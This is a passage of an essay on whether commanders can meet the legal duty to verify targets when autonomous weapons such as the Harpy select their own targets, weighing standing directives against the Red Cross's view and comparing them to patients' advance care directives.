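Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding how the law classifies the target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one they assessed. A commander who activates a weapon that selects its own target cannot do the last task, because the weapon has not yet selected one.

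His example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar whose signal matches its library of enemy air defences. People have decided in advance that such radars are lawful targets and set how close the match must be. The weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and picks out the individual radar.

The Red Cross holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon is activated, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. It therefore wants tight limits on targets, time and place. Sari objects that the Red Cross also expects attackers to keep checking their information during an attack, which only the machine can do if the weapon selects its own targets.

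He sees three options when an attack requires a legal assessment. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which is slow, and impossible for a convoy without a communications link. It can make the assessment itself, but current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can disengage whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle, which requires the least advanced technology but means forgoing many attacks.

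The third option is the natural reply to the objection about foresight. A commander does not have to imagine every event if the directive limits the weapon to a short list of targets and requires it to hold fire otherwise. For example, nobody needs to have foreseen the wounded farmer, because the gun is not allowed to shoot at any vehicle.

But this protects only against surprises that look different from what the commander authorised. Suppose the drone from the village circles round to the open side of the road, and it is carrying medicine. It is small, close and approaching the trucks, so it meets every condition in the directive, just as the Tornado met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile. Nothing in the directive would stop the gun from firing.

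A defender of directives can answer that this is also true of other weapons. An artillery shell may be in the air for 40 seconds, long enough for a car to drive to where the shell will land. The officer who fired it accepted some risk of hitting a car without consenting to hit that one. Officers are responsible for whether that risk was reasonable given what they knew and could have found out. Similarly, a commander who signs a directive accepts a rate of error without consenting to each error.

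This answer is convincing if the commander has a real basis for judging the risk. The directive should record what the commander checked, such as whether aid groups fly drones in the area and how often the gun fired at harmless drones in tests. Signing the directive would not excuse the mistake if the commander had never asked about aid flights. The directive should also expire quickly, because Ireland's point about the operator's assessment applies to directives too.

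A commander's directive also differs from a patient's care directive in two ways. The patient mostly risks his or her own body, while the commander risks the lives of villagers who never agreed to it. A doctor or relative can interpret the patient's document if something unexpected happens, whereas the gun can only apply the conditions as written. Both differences are reasons to authorise less in advance than a patient might, and to revise directives after every error or near miss. If a gun has shot down an aid drone and someone has passed on the record, the next commander on that road has to allow for other aid drones.
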